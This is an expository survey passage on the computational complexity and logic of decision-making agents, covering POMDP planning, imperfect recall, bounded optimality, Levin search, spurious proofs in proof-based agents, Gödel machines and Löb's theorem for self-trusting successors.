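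The usual method is again a reduction, but the translation must take only polynomial time. Many reductions start from *3SAT*, which asks whether some choice of true or false for the variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has three entries, as in "x or not y or z". 3SAT is NP-complete, so if every instance of it can be translated this way into an instance of some decision problem, a fast algorithm for the decision problem would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Such a hardness result is conditional on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved. It also concerns methods that work for all instances as they grow, and many individual instances may be easy.

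### Planning when part of the world is hidden

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares agents that see the current state of the world with agents that see only part of it. For an agent that sees the state, planning takes polynomial time. Over a fixed number of steps, the agent can work backwards, finding the best action in each state at the last step, then at the second-last step, and so on. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it evaluates an action a million times. The problem is also P-complete, so splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up much.

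If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is the finite-horizon version of the POMDP from the previous section. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The agent may now have to act differently after every sequence of signals, and with two possible signals per step there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of length 100.

The hardness comes from the alternation between the agent's choices and chance. Some formulas have the form "there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ …", followed by a list of clauses, and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. Each formula can be turned into a world in which one clause is picked at random at the start and hidden from the agent. The agent chooses a value for x₁, a coin toss sets y₁, the agent sees the result and chooses a value for x₂,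 and so on. At the end the agent earns 1 if these values make the hidden clause true. To get an expected reward of 1, the agent must satisfy every clause however the coins land, and some policy does this exactly when the formula is true. The world's state only has to record the clause, the step, the last coin toss and whether the clause is true yet, so 20 clauses and 10 steps need at most 800 states.

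The problem is in PSPACE if the number of steps is at most the number of states. An algorithm can explore the tree of actions and signals one branch at a time and reuse the same memory for each branch. The search may take a very long time, but it needs little memory.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem remains hard even if the agent considers only policies with a short description. Computing the expected reward of a single such policy is already complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that contains questions such as whether a random process outputs "yes" more than half of the time. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that one can check using a PP solver.

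| Who plans, and over which policies | Complexity with a finite horizon |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state, any policy | PSPACE-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state, small policies only | NP^PP-complete |
| Several agents with a common reward, each with its own signals | NEXP-complete |

A "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a certificate that may be exponentially long. NEXP is provably larger than P, so the hardness in the last row, unlike that in the other rows, does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

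All these results measure running time against the length of the world's description. The complexity classes in the table would change if the description listed a few yes-or-no facts instead of every state. Ten such facts give 1,024 states, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states may take exponential time in the number of facts.

### An agent that forgets

The agents in the previous subsection remember everything they have seen and done. An agent that doesn't has *imperfect recall*. The standard example, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, is the *absent-minded driver*, who passes several identical exits and can't tell at any of them whether he has passed one before. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with three exits, where only the third leads anywhere worthwhile. As a universe program, the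 problem looks like this:

```
def U():
    if A() == "exit": return 0
    if A() == "exit": return 0
    if A() == "exit": return 6
    return 0
```

A deterministic driver either exits at once or never exits, and gets 0 both times. So neither of the two possible tables is any good. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit can do better. If he continues with probability c each time, his expected payoff is

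6·c·c·(1 − c).

The derivative is zero when 2c = 3c², so the best probability is c = 2/3, with an expected payoff of 8/9. This problem is an exception to the earlier argument that some table is best in every fair problem with finitely many observations and actions. That argument holds for deterministic programs, and here a random program does better than all of them.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that forgetting describes some programs as well as absent-minded people. A program may run in several places at once, or somebody may test it in a simulation before using it in the real world. The copy that acts later has no record of what the simulated copy did. The same is true in the Newcomb program, where the predictor's call to A() is the simulation and the final choice is the later act.

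Choosing one probability is easy, but Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard when there are many to choose together. One of their proofs turns a 3SAT formula into a game in which chance picks a clause uniformly at random. The agent must then give values for the clause's three variables, one at a time. It sees only the name of the current variable, and remembers neither the earlier questions nor its answers. It earns 1 if its answers make the clause true. A table of answers therefore assigns true or false to every variable, and its expected payoff is 1 exactly when it satisfies all the clauses. Randomising doesn't help, because a random policy that always wins must be a mixture of tables that always win. UDT1.1, which maximises over whole input-output tables, would have to solve this problem even if it had a perfect "mathematical intuition" for what each table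 leads to.

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that an agent with perfect recall can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which contains every possible course of events. This is consistent with the PSPACE result for POMDPs, where the agent also remembers everything, because that result is relative to the size of the POMDP's description, and the tree can be exponentially larger. With imperfect recall, the problem stays hard even when the whole tree is written out.

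The problem stays hard even if a small margin of error is allowed. Tewolde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get within a margin epsilon of the best payoff in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/epsilon, unless every problem in NP has a randomised algorithm that is never wrong and is fast on average. Here epsilon is a fraction of the range between the best and worst payoffs. The result holds even for games in which the agent acts at most twice and can't tell any of its situations apart. Deciding exactly whether a target payoff is possible is probably harder still, partly because the best probabilities can be irrational. In 2020 Hugo Gimbert and colleagues showed that this question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem that lies between NP and PSPACE.

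The agent could look for a policy it has no reason to change, rather than the best one. This idea has two versions, which differ in what a change involves. In the causal version, the driver supposes that he departs from his policy only at the current exit. If his policy is to exit every time, he expects that if he continues now, he will exit at the next junction and get 0, so he sees no reason to change and keeps a policy worth 0. In the evidential version, he supposes that whatever he does now he also does at every exit he can't tell apart from this one, which leads him to c = 2/3.

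The evidential version can also settle on a suboptimal policy if the agent has more than one kind of input. Suppose a world calls the agent once with input 1 and once with input 2, and the agent gets 1 if both outputs are "left", 2 if both are "right", and nothing otherwise. An agent that answers "left" to both would get nothing if it changed only one answer. Both versions allow such failures, but policies that satisfy them are easier to compute than optimal ones. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues show that an algorithm can find such policies in polynomial time if the allowed error isn't too small, though for the evidential version their proof needs a fixed limit on the number of actions per input.

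A game between a forgetful agent and an opponent may not even have an equilibrium. In another of their examples, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a direction before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper guesses wrong. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper jumps that way. If she chooses at random, her choices often disagree, and she would do better to pick one side both times. So no pair of strategies is stable. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium, even an approximate one, is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

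### The best reply to a simple opponent

In the program game, the opponent can be so complicated that the best reply is uncomputable. A *finite automaton* is a much simpler opponent. It has finitely many internal states, plays a fixed move in each, and changes state according to the other player's move. Itzhak Gilboa analysed the complexity of computing a best reply to such opponents in 1988.

A single known automaton is easy to play against because the player can track its state and plan with that state visible. For example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the automaton that repeats its opponent's last move has two states, one where it will cooperate next and one where it will defect next. In the long run the player goes round some cycle of states, and only three simple cycles need to be compared. Always cooperating earns 2 per round, always defecting earns 1, and alternating earns (3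 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

The task becomes NP-hard if the player doesn't know which of several automata it faces. Take a 3SAT instance with n variables and build one automaton for each clause. Each automaton defects for the first n rounds and treats the player's moves in those rounds as values for the variables, with C for true and D for false. If the values satisfy its clause, the automaton cooperates forever afterwards, and otherwise it defects forever. Each automaton needs only about 2n states. The player faces one of them at random and can't tell which one during the first n rounds. If the player defects from then on, its average payoff approaches 3 against a cooperating automaton and 1 against a defecting one. So the player can expect a long-run average of 3 exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause.

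Limits on the players can also improve the outcome. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes a theorem by Neyman about a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. For unlimited players, the only equilibrium is mutual defection in every round, because each player wants to defect in the last round, and so also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. If both players are automata whose number of states is less than an exponential function of the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

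### Deciding what to think about

An agent short of time might first decide which calculations are worth doing, which is called *metareasoning*. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proved that some of these decisions are themselves computationally hard.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's first example, a newspaper company has a few hours each night to compute better routes for its delivery trucks in three cities, and it knows how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4, but only by dropping that plan and spending all six on the third city. Deciding whether the company can reach a given total is NP-complete, because it includes the problem of packing the most valuable items into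 a knapsack of limited size. The computing time needed before any savings appear corresponds to the weight of an item. If each additional hour saved less than the one before, the problem could be solved in polynomial time, but Conitzer and Sandholm note that many algorithms have a setup phase that yields no improvement. They add that the hardness is weak, which may leave room for methods that are fast when the numbers are small.

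The search is even harder when the agent doesn't know what a calculation will reveal. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig for gold at one site, silver at a second or copper at a third, or leave without digging. Gold is worth 5, silver 3, copper 2 and leaving 1. The robot has five hours for tests. The silver test takes three hours and the others take two each. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, it tests for gold, because even a successful test for copper couldn't change its choice. If there is no silver, it tests for copper. In general, it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular test is a good first step, even if each option has at most one test and that test reveals the option's value.

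The hardest of these problems concerns an agent that can ask a limited number of questions to find out what state the world is in. For instance, a robot at the edge of a floor may need to find out whether the gap in front of it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Its second question should depend on the answer to the first, and the answers are partly random. Choosing questions well is therefore like planning with hidden states, and it is PSPACE-hard.

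Even where metareasoning takes polynomial time, it uses time the agent could have spent on the original problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows this for a class of planning problems whose states the agent can observe. Metareasoning about these problems takes appreciably longer than planning, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between the two. That decision is a meta-metareasoning problem, and the regress has no natural end. Conitzer and Sandholm don't regard their results as an argument against metareasoning. They recommend looking for fast approximate methods and for special cases that can be solved exactly and quickly.

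### The cost of finding a proof

An agent that chooses by proving theorems of the form "A() = a implies U() = u" has to find the proofs. It can check a proof quickly, but finding one by trying every text is slow. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 symbols, or about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹, and each additional symbol multiplies that number by 50.

As with policies, the size of the search doesn't show that there is no shortcut. Deciding whether a sentence φ has a proof in PA of at most k symbols is NP-complete if k is written in *unary*, as a row of k strokes. The problem is in NP because the proof is a certificate, and in unary it is no longer than the input. In decimal, a ten-digit k would allow proofs of billions of symbols, so the certificate could be exponentially longer than the input.

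The question is as hard as anything in NP. Given a 3SAT instance, let φ be the sentence "some choice of values satisfies all these clauses". If such a choice exists, PA can prove φ by writing down the values and checking the clauses one by one. The length of this proof is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the instance, which we can take as k. If no such choice exists, φ is false, and PA cannot prove it because PA is sound. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore solve 3SAT.

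Without a limit on proof length, the question of whether a proof exists would be undecidable, since PA proves "M halts" exactly when M halts. A limit, such as the one in bounded FairBot, makes the search finite but not fast. It is harder for an agent to establish that no short proof exists than to establish that one does, because finding one proof is enough to show existence, while no known general method of ruling out a short proof is much better than trying the candidates.

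### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin found a search method for checkable answers that is, in a certain sense, as fast as any other. Chen and Flum, in *On Optimal Inverters*, state it for an arbitrary algorithm F. Given y, the task is to find an x such that F(x) = y. For proof search, F can be the algorithm that checks a proof and returns its last line, so x is a proof of the sentence y.

The method lists all programs and runs them in parallel. In each round, every program gets twice as many steps as the one after it on the list. In the next round, every program gets twice as many steps as before, and one more program joins. Whenever a program produces an answer x, the method runs F on it and stops if F(x) = y. Because of this check, it never accepts a wrong answer, even though most of the programs are useless.

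If the fastest program for the task is number j on the list, it gets about one step in every 2ʲ. The search therefore takes about 2ʲ times as long as that program would need to find and check its answer. This factor is the same for every y, so the method is optimal up to a constant factor.

The constant factor is about 10¹⁵ for the 50th program in the list, which turns one second into 36 million years. If the list is ordered by length, that program has at most five bits. A better schedule gives each program of n bits about 2⁻ⁿ of the time, provided that no program is the beginning of another. The factor is then 2ⁿ. For a program of 1,000 bits, about two lines of print, that is about 10³⁰¹.

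Chen and Flum also report a theorem of Yuri Gurevich that P = NP exactly when Levin's method solves satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. Anyone can write this program today, but nobody knows whether it runs in polynomial time on them. Levin's guarantee only bounds the search's running time relative to that of the fastest program, which might itself be slow.

The guarantee also requires that answers can be checked. If an agent can compute the expected payoff of any given table, it can use the method to find one with an expected payoff of at least 10, though the search never ends if no such table exists. To check that a table is the best one, however, the agent would have to rule out all the others.

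### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian propose to change the target. Most theories of rational choice ask for the best action and ignore the time it takes to find it. A chess program of this type would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. I. J. Good proposed in 1971 to count the cost of deliberation as well, but finding the best deliberation for a single decision can be harder than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian look for the best *program* for a particular machine. Given a machine M and a set of environments E with probabilities p(E), a program l is *bounded-optimal* if it maximises

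Σ p(E)·V(l, M, E),

where V(l, M, E) is the utility that results when l runs on M in environment E. This is Dai's weighted sum again, but now the program has to fit into the machine's memory, and the world doesn't wait for it to finish. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because the number is finite, one of them must be best, which was not certain when the programs could have any length.

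They find the bounded-optimal program for a simple kind of agent that has a set of decision rules. Each rule takes a known time and recommends an action of known expected quality. The agent runs some of its rules in a fixed order and acts on the best recommendation it has when it stops. For example, three rules in their paper have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds.

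- With a fixed deadline, the agent should run only the best rule that finishes in time. For a deadline of 6 seconds, this is the rule with quality 0.5.
- If each second costs a fixed amount, it should run only the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the cost. At 0.05 per second, the three rules are worth 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest rule is best.
- If the deadline comes at a random time, it may pay to run several rules in order of quality, so that the agent has something to fall back on. For a deadline spread evenly over 10 seconds, running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

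For random deadlines, Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence of n rules. These algorithms take time proportional to n² or n³ if the deadline has a uniform or an exponential distribution. For other distributions, the time also grows with the total running time of the rules. In a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network at the most favourable sorting speed, without additional hardware.

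Exact bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" also defines a looser version. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. The paper constructs such a program for deadlines that aren't known in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best result. This needs a machine about four times as fast, because the last program run may be designed for up to twice the available time, and the earlier runs together take about as long as the last. The factor is much smaller than Levin's because this method is given a good program for each deadline, whereas Levin's has to find one among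 all possible programs.

A designer still has to find those good programs. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from, and they expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs. The difficulty is real even for the forgetful agent that answers questions about 3SAT variables. Its best program is a table with one bit for each variable, which fits into a very small memory and gives each answer immediately, so the machine's limits hardly matter. But a designer who could always find the table quickly would have a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

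## What goes wrong when an agent proves facts about itself

An agent that acts on proofs can choose badly even if it has unlimited time and all its proofs are correct. Suppose the agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its utility is the amount it takes.

```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == 5 else 10
```

This agent works like the proof-searching agent that took one box in Newcomb's problem. For each action a, it looks for a proof of "A() = a implies U() = u", and it then takes the action with the highest u. The text of U() is enough to prove "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" and "A() = 10 implies U() = 10". If the agent finds these two proofs, it takes the $10.

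But an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so if the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is also true. If the agent finds a proof of this sentence first, it will treat the $10 note as worthless and take the $5, which makes the sentence true. A *spurious proof* is a valid proof of a statement "if I do a, the result is u" that is true only because the agent does not do a.

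### The 5-and-10 problem, line by line

Löb's theorem shows that some agents do find such a proof. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts. The agent can find out whether a sentence has a proof in PA by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for one halts.

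For each action a, the agent goes down a list of possible utilities and stores the first u for which PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u". Suppose the list for the $5 note is 5, 0, 10 and the list for the $10 note is 0, 5, 10. These lists are part of the agent's code, so PA can prove facts about them.

1. PA proves "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" from the text of U().
2. PA therefore proves that the agent stores 5 for the $5 note, because 5 is first on that list and PA can check the proof in line 1.
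3. Now reason inside PA and suppose that □(A() = 5). Then □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one note.
4. It follows that □(A() = 10 implies U() = 0), because an implication with a false first part is true.
5. The agent therefore stores 0 for the $10 note, because 0 is first on that list.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, A() = 5.
7. Lines 3 to 6 show that PA proves □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() = 5.

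PA is sound, so the agent takes the $5. It never makes a mistake in logic, and everything it has proved is true.

Line 5 depends on the order of the search. If the agent tried 10 first for the $10 note, it would store 10 and the argument would fail. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent always stores either the first value on an action's list or the true payoff, so only the first value on each list matters. If the agent stored some other value for action a, PA would prove two different payoffs for a, and so would prove A() ≠ a. Then every implication that starts with "A() = a" would have a proof, including the one with the first value on the list, so the agent would have stored that value instead.

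With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first value on the better action's list is below both the worse action's true payoff and the first value on the worse action's list. A tie counts as "below" if the agent breaks ties in favour of the worse action. For the two notes, this gives the following results.

| First value tried for $5 | First value tried for $10 | Note the agent takes |
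|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $5 if ties go to the $5 note, otherwise $10 |
| 0 | 5 | $10 |
| Any | 10 | $10 |

A programmer who lists the utilities from lowest to highest for both actions gets the third row, where the result depends on a seemingly unimportant tie-breaking rule.

The problem also arises without an oracle. The agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gets its proofs from a separate program Q and checks them. If Q supplies a valid proof that one action gives u and every other action gives at most u, the agent takes that action. Let X be the sentence "taking the $5 gives 5, and doing anything else gives at most 5", and let Q search for a proof of X. If X has a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes the $5. The first half of X is then true by the text of U(), and the second half is vacuously true because the agent does nothing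 else. PA can reproduce this argument, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent verifies it and takes the $5.

This can happen even if nobody designs Q maliciously. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it returns 10. A genuine proof about the $10 note has to trace that computation, but a spurious proof doesn't and may be much shorter. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious one first.

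### Doing what PA proves impossible

Vladimir Nesov proposed adding a rule at the start of the agent's program that makes the agent do an action a immediately if PA proves A() ≠ a. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls this playing chicken with the universe.

Suppose an agent with this rule could find a spurious proof of "A() = 10 implies U() = 0". PA also proves "A() = 10 implies U() = 10", so it would prove A() ≠ 10. The rule would then make the agent do something that PA had proved it doesn't do. Since PA is sound, this never happens, so there is no spurious proof to find. The agent never uses the rule, and it takes the $10.

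The argument requires PA to be sound, not just consistent. PA can prove the output of an ordinary program by following its run, so proving a false statement about that output would lead to a contradiction. But this agent consults an oracle. If it checks the $5 note first, it takes the $10 under the rule only after the oracle finds no proof of A() ≠ 5. PA can't generally confirm that a proof doesn't exist, so PA could prove the false sentence A() ≠ 10 without proving A() = 10.

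The rule also prevents the agent from proving what it will do. If PA proved A() = 10, it would also prove A() ≠ 5, and the rule would make the agent take the $5. To prove that the agent takes the $10, people have to assume that PA is sound, which PA itself can't prove.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and because it is unclear whether the agent would delete the rule if it could. The oracle is also uncomputable, and the agent needs a provable payoff for every action, which it often lacks in games between players with different programs or payoffs.

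### Choosing the order of the search

The agent can get the same protection from the order of its search. If every list starts with a value higher than any possible payoff, a proof of A() ≠ a makes the agent store this impossible value for a. It then takes an action with that stored value, so PA has again proved something false.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that starting every list with such a value, or with the highest possible payoff, is the only way to guarantee the best action when the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible. If some list starts with a lower value f, another action might pay more than f and the action on that list might pay even more, so the agent could miss the best action. This argument needs enough possible payoffs above f. For example, if there are two actions and the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, the agent can safely start one list with 10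 and the other with 5, as long as ties go to the action whose list starts with 5.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for an action that provably leads there and takes the first one it finds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it starts with the payoff of 3 and finds no proof for either action. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating gives 2, and cooperates.

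A spurious proof is harmless for this agent. If PA proved that the agent doesn't do a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take the first action for which it found such a proof. That action can't be a, because then PA would have proved something false, so it is another action that does lead to the best outcome.

This protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose we use the same procedure to find the best action for a program that always outputs "low". Outputting "high" would give 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. PA proves that the program doesn't output "medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "medium", it gets 3. If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". Soares and Fallenstein had hoped for a definition of the best action for any agent, and this procedure doesn't provide one.

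### Comparing proof lengths

An agent without an oracle can first search until it has found a payoff proof for each action. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs. The agent then checks all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for one showing that A() ≠ a for some action a. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the best payoff it found.

Suppose this agent first finds a spurious proof that the $10 note is worth 0. The genuine proof that it is worth 10 is short, because it follows directly from the text of U(). Combining the two gives a proof of A() ≠ 10 that is still much shorter than 10ᴸ. The agent would find a proof of this kind and then take the action that PA had proved it doesn't take. This time PA's consistency is enough to rule that out, because the agent is an ordinary program and PA could also prove that it takes the action.

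The guarantee fails if the genuine proof is longer than 10ᴸ. This could happen if U() runs a long enough computation before it pays out the $10. Rewriting U() as an equivalent but more obscure program can also lengthen the proof. The search is finite but too slow to be practical, since even for L = 100 it covers proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

### When "if I did a" means more than "implies"

Some misleading implications don't depend on a proof that the agent won't act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives this example:

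```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10" else 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 should be worth 10. But PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", as follows. If the agent takes action 1, PA must have proved that action 1 gives 10. This proof can be checked within PA, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1 and that U() returns 10. PA then proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem is possible only if PA is inconsistent, and in that case U() returns 0. The agent therefore never finds a proof that action 1 gives 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

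Nesov's rule doesn't help, because PA has no proof of A() ≠ 1 for the rule to act on. To prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, PA would have to prove that a certain sentence has no proof, which would imply that PA is consistent.

The agent needs to know what would happen if it did something that it logically can't do. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*, and on the usual theory all counterpossibles are true. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that mathematicians already distinguish true ones from false ones. For example, no algorithm can decide which sentences of logic are valid. It is true that if one could, the halting problem would also be decidable, but false that all of arithmetical truth would be decidable too. If a theory could make the same distinction for actions, it might accept "if I took the $10, I would get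 10" and reject "if I took the $10, I would get 0".

Soares and Fallenstein consider a graph with a node for each algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on its output. The agent would set its own node to "cooperate" and work out the effects, much as causal decision theory does with physical actions. But to draw the graph, it would have to recognise its own algorithm even when written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also need a rule for how changing its output affects an algorithm that only tends to agree with it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no such rule and aren't sure a general one exists.

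Another suggestion, from the comments on "A model of UDT with a halting oracle", is to let the agent act at random with a tiny probability, so that no action is impossible. In Newcomb's problem, if the prediction and the choice use the same random numbers, the opaque box is still full whenever the agent takes only that box. If the random numbers are independent, the agent can infer almost nothing about the prediction from a random decision to take one box. An agent that normally takes both boxes would then expect to get almost nothing from taking one, so it would continue to take both.

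### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher proposed a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than its predictor. We can write the predictor as a program P() that searches for a proof of at most N symbols that the agent takes one box, and returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 2 otherwise.

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
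    return box2 if A() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The agent searches for payoff proofs as before and can handle proofs much longer than N. Whatever P() returns, the agent can trace P()'s run and prove what the second box contains. It can then prove that taking both boxes gives 1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. P() therefore finds no proof that the agent takes one box, so the second box is empty and the agent gets 1,000. The program "return 1" gets 1,000,000 because P() can easily prove that this program takes one box.

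The predictor is reasoning correctly here. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev in which the agent has more computing power but the predictor has stronger axioms. Those axioms prove that the agent's formal system is sound, just as standard set theory proves that PA is sound. The predictor can then use the short argument above to prove that the agent takes both boxes, without running the agent's long search.

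Some people reply that the problem is unfair, though calling it unfair doesn't help an agent that has to face such a predictor. The payoff depends on more than the action, because two programs that both take one box can get different payoffs if P() can analyse only one of them. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists a post whose title asks whether the problem is unfair. In the discussion of the oracle model, its author admits that he has no good account of problems that are even slightly unfair, such as this one.

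The agent could also choose a policy for how to act on each possible result of simulating the predictor before it runs the simulation, using a calculation simple enough for P() to follow. If the policy is to take one box whatever the simulation shows, the second box is full. This is updateless decision theory with the result of a calculation in place of an observation. But the agent has to choose while it still knows very little. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that the beliefs of an agent that hasn't yet had time to think can be almost anything.

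One can also accept the result. An agent that has worked out what the second box contains is in much the same position as someone who can see into it, and Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is then rational. On this view, the agent makes no mistake in taking both boxes, though a programmer may have good reason to build a different agent.

### A machine that rewrites itself

An agent that can change its own program faces another version of the original problem, because it has to decide whether a different program would do better. Schmidhuber first proposed the *Gödel machine* in 2003 and describes it in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005). The machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

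The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part deals with the environment, and the other searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, what the machine knows about its environment, and the utility it should maximise. The second part produces pairs that consist of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It stops when a proof ends with a theorem of the form

utility if the machine makes this rewrite at time t > utility if it keeps its current program at time t.

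The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof search. It only has to prove which utility is higher, without having to calculate either. The time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, making a rewrite approved in this way is better than waiting for the search to produce another one. This is because "keep the current program" covers everything the current program would do later, including any rewrites it would find. If a rewrite is worth 100 but waiting would lead to one worth 105, even after subtracting everything lost by waiting, the required theorem is false. The machine therefore doesn't accept a small improvement if that would make it miss a larger one.

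The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that in some environments it can never prove any rewrite useful. The theorem also doesn't show that the machine will ever become the best possible program, since it compares a rewrite only with what the current program would do otherwise.

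The assumption of consistency also looks too weak, as it was in the argument for Nesov's rule, because consistent axioms can be false. If they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem needs axioms that are true of the machine and its environment.

A Gödel machine's initial proof search is a version of Levin's method, which has an enormous constant factor. Hutter had earlier designed universal problem solvers with fixed proof searchers, and Schmidhuber estimates that their constant slowdowns are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can in principle remove much of the slowdown by rewriting its own searcher. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile. But finding rewrites sooner is valuable only if the rewrites are good. To establish this in general,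 the machine would have to prove that the theorems it will find later are true.

### Why a system can't certify itself

Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe, and the agent could build a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before building it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can prove that if the successor does b, then PA proves "b is safe", but it still has to prove that if PA proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this last implication for a particular b only if it proves that b is safe. If PA could prove the implication for every b, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

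The agent could check each of the successor's actions in advance, but it would then have to do all the successor's thinking itself. It could instead use a stronger system than its successor does. An agent that uses PA together with axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true can approve a successor that uses PA, but not one that uses the same stronger system. Adding more axioms of this kind gives a series of systems, and an agent using one of them can approve only successors that use a lower one. An agent that starts ten levels above PA can approve a successor nine levels above it, which can approve one at eight, and after ten generations the agents are back at PA.

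A puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* shows why adding an axiom is different from having a proof. In ordinary logic, if adding H as an assumption lets us prove C, then we can prove "H implies C" without it. Applied to Löb's theorem, this seems to give (□C → C) → C for every sentence C. But □C → C is true whenever C has no proof, so every unprovable sentence, including 2 = 1, would be true.

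The mistake is at line 9 of the earlier proof of Löb's theorem, which goes from ψ to □ψ. This step is valid only if PA proves ψ on its own. If we assumed □C → C instead of proving it in PA, we have proved ψ in a larger system, but □ still refers to proofs in PA. The claim that whatever PA proves is true is therefore a further assumption, and a system that includes it needs yet another assumption to establish that its own theorems are true.

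### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this idea for agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The second agent may be the first one at a later time.

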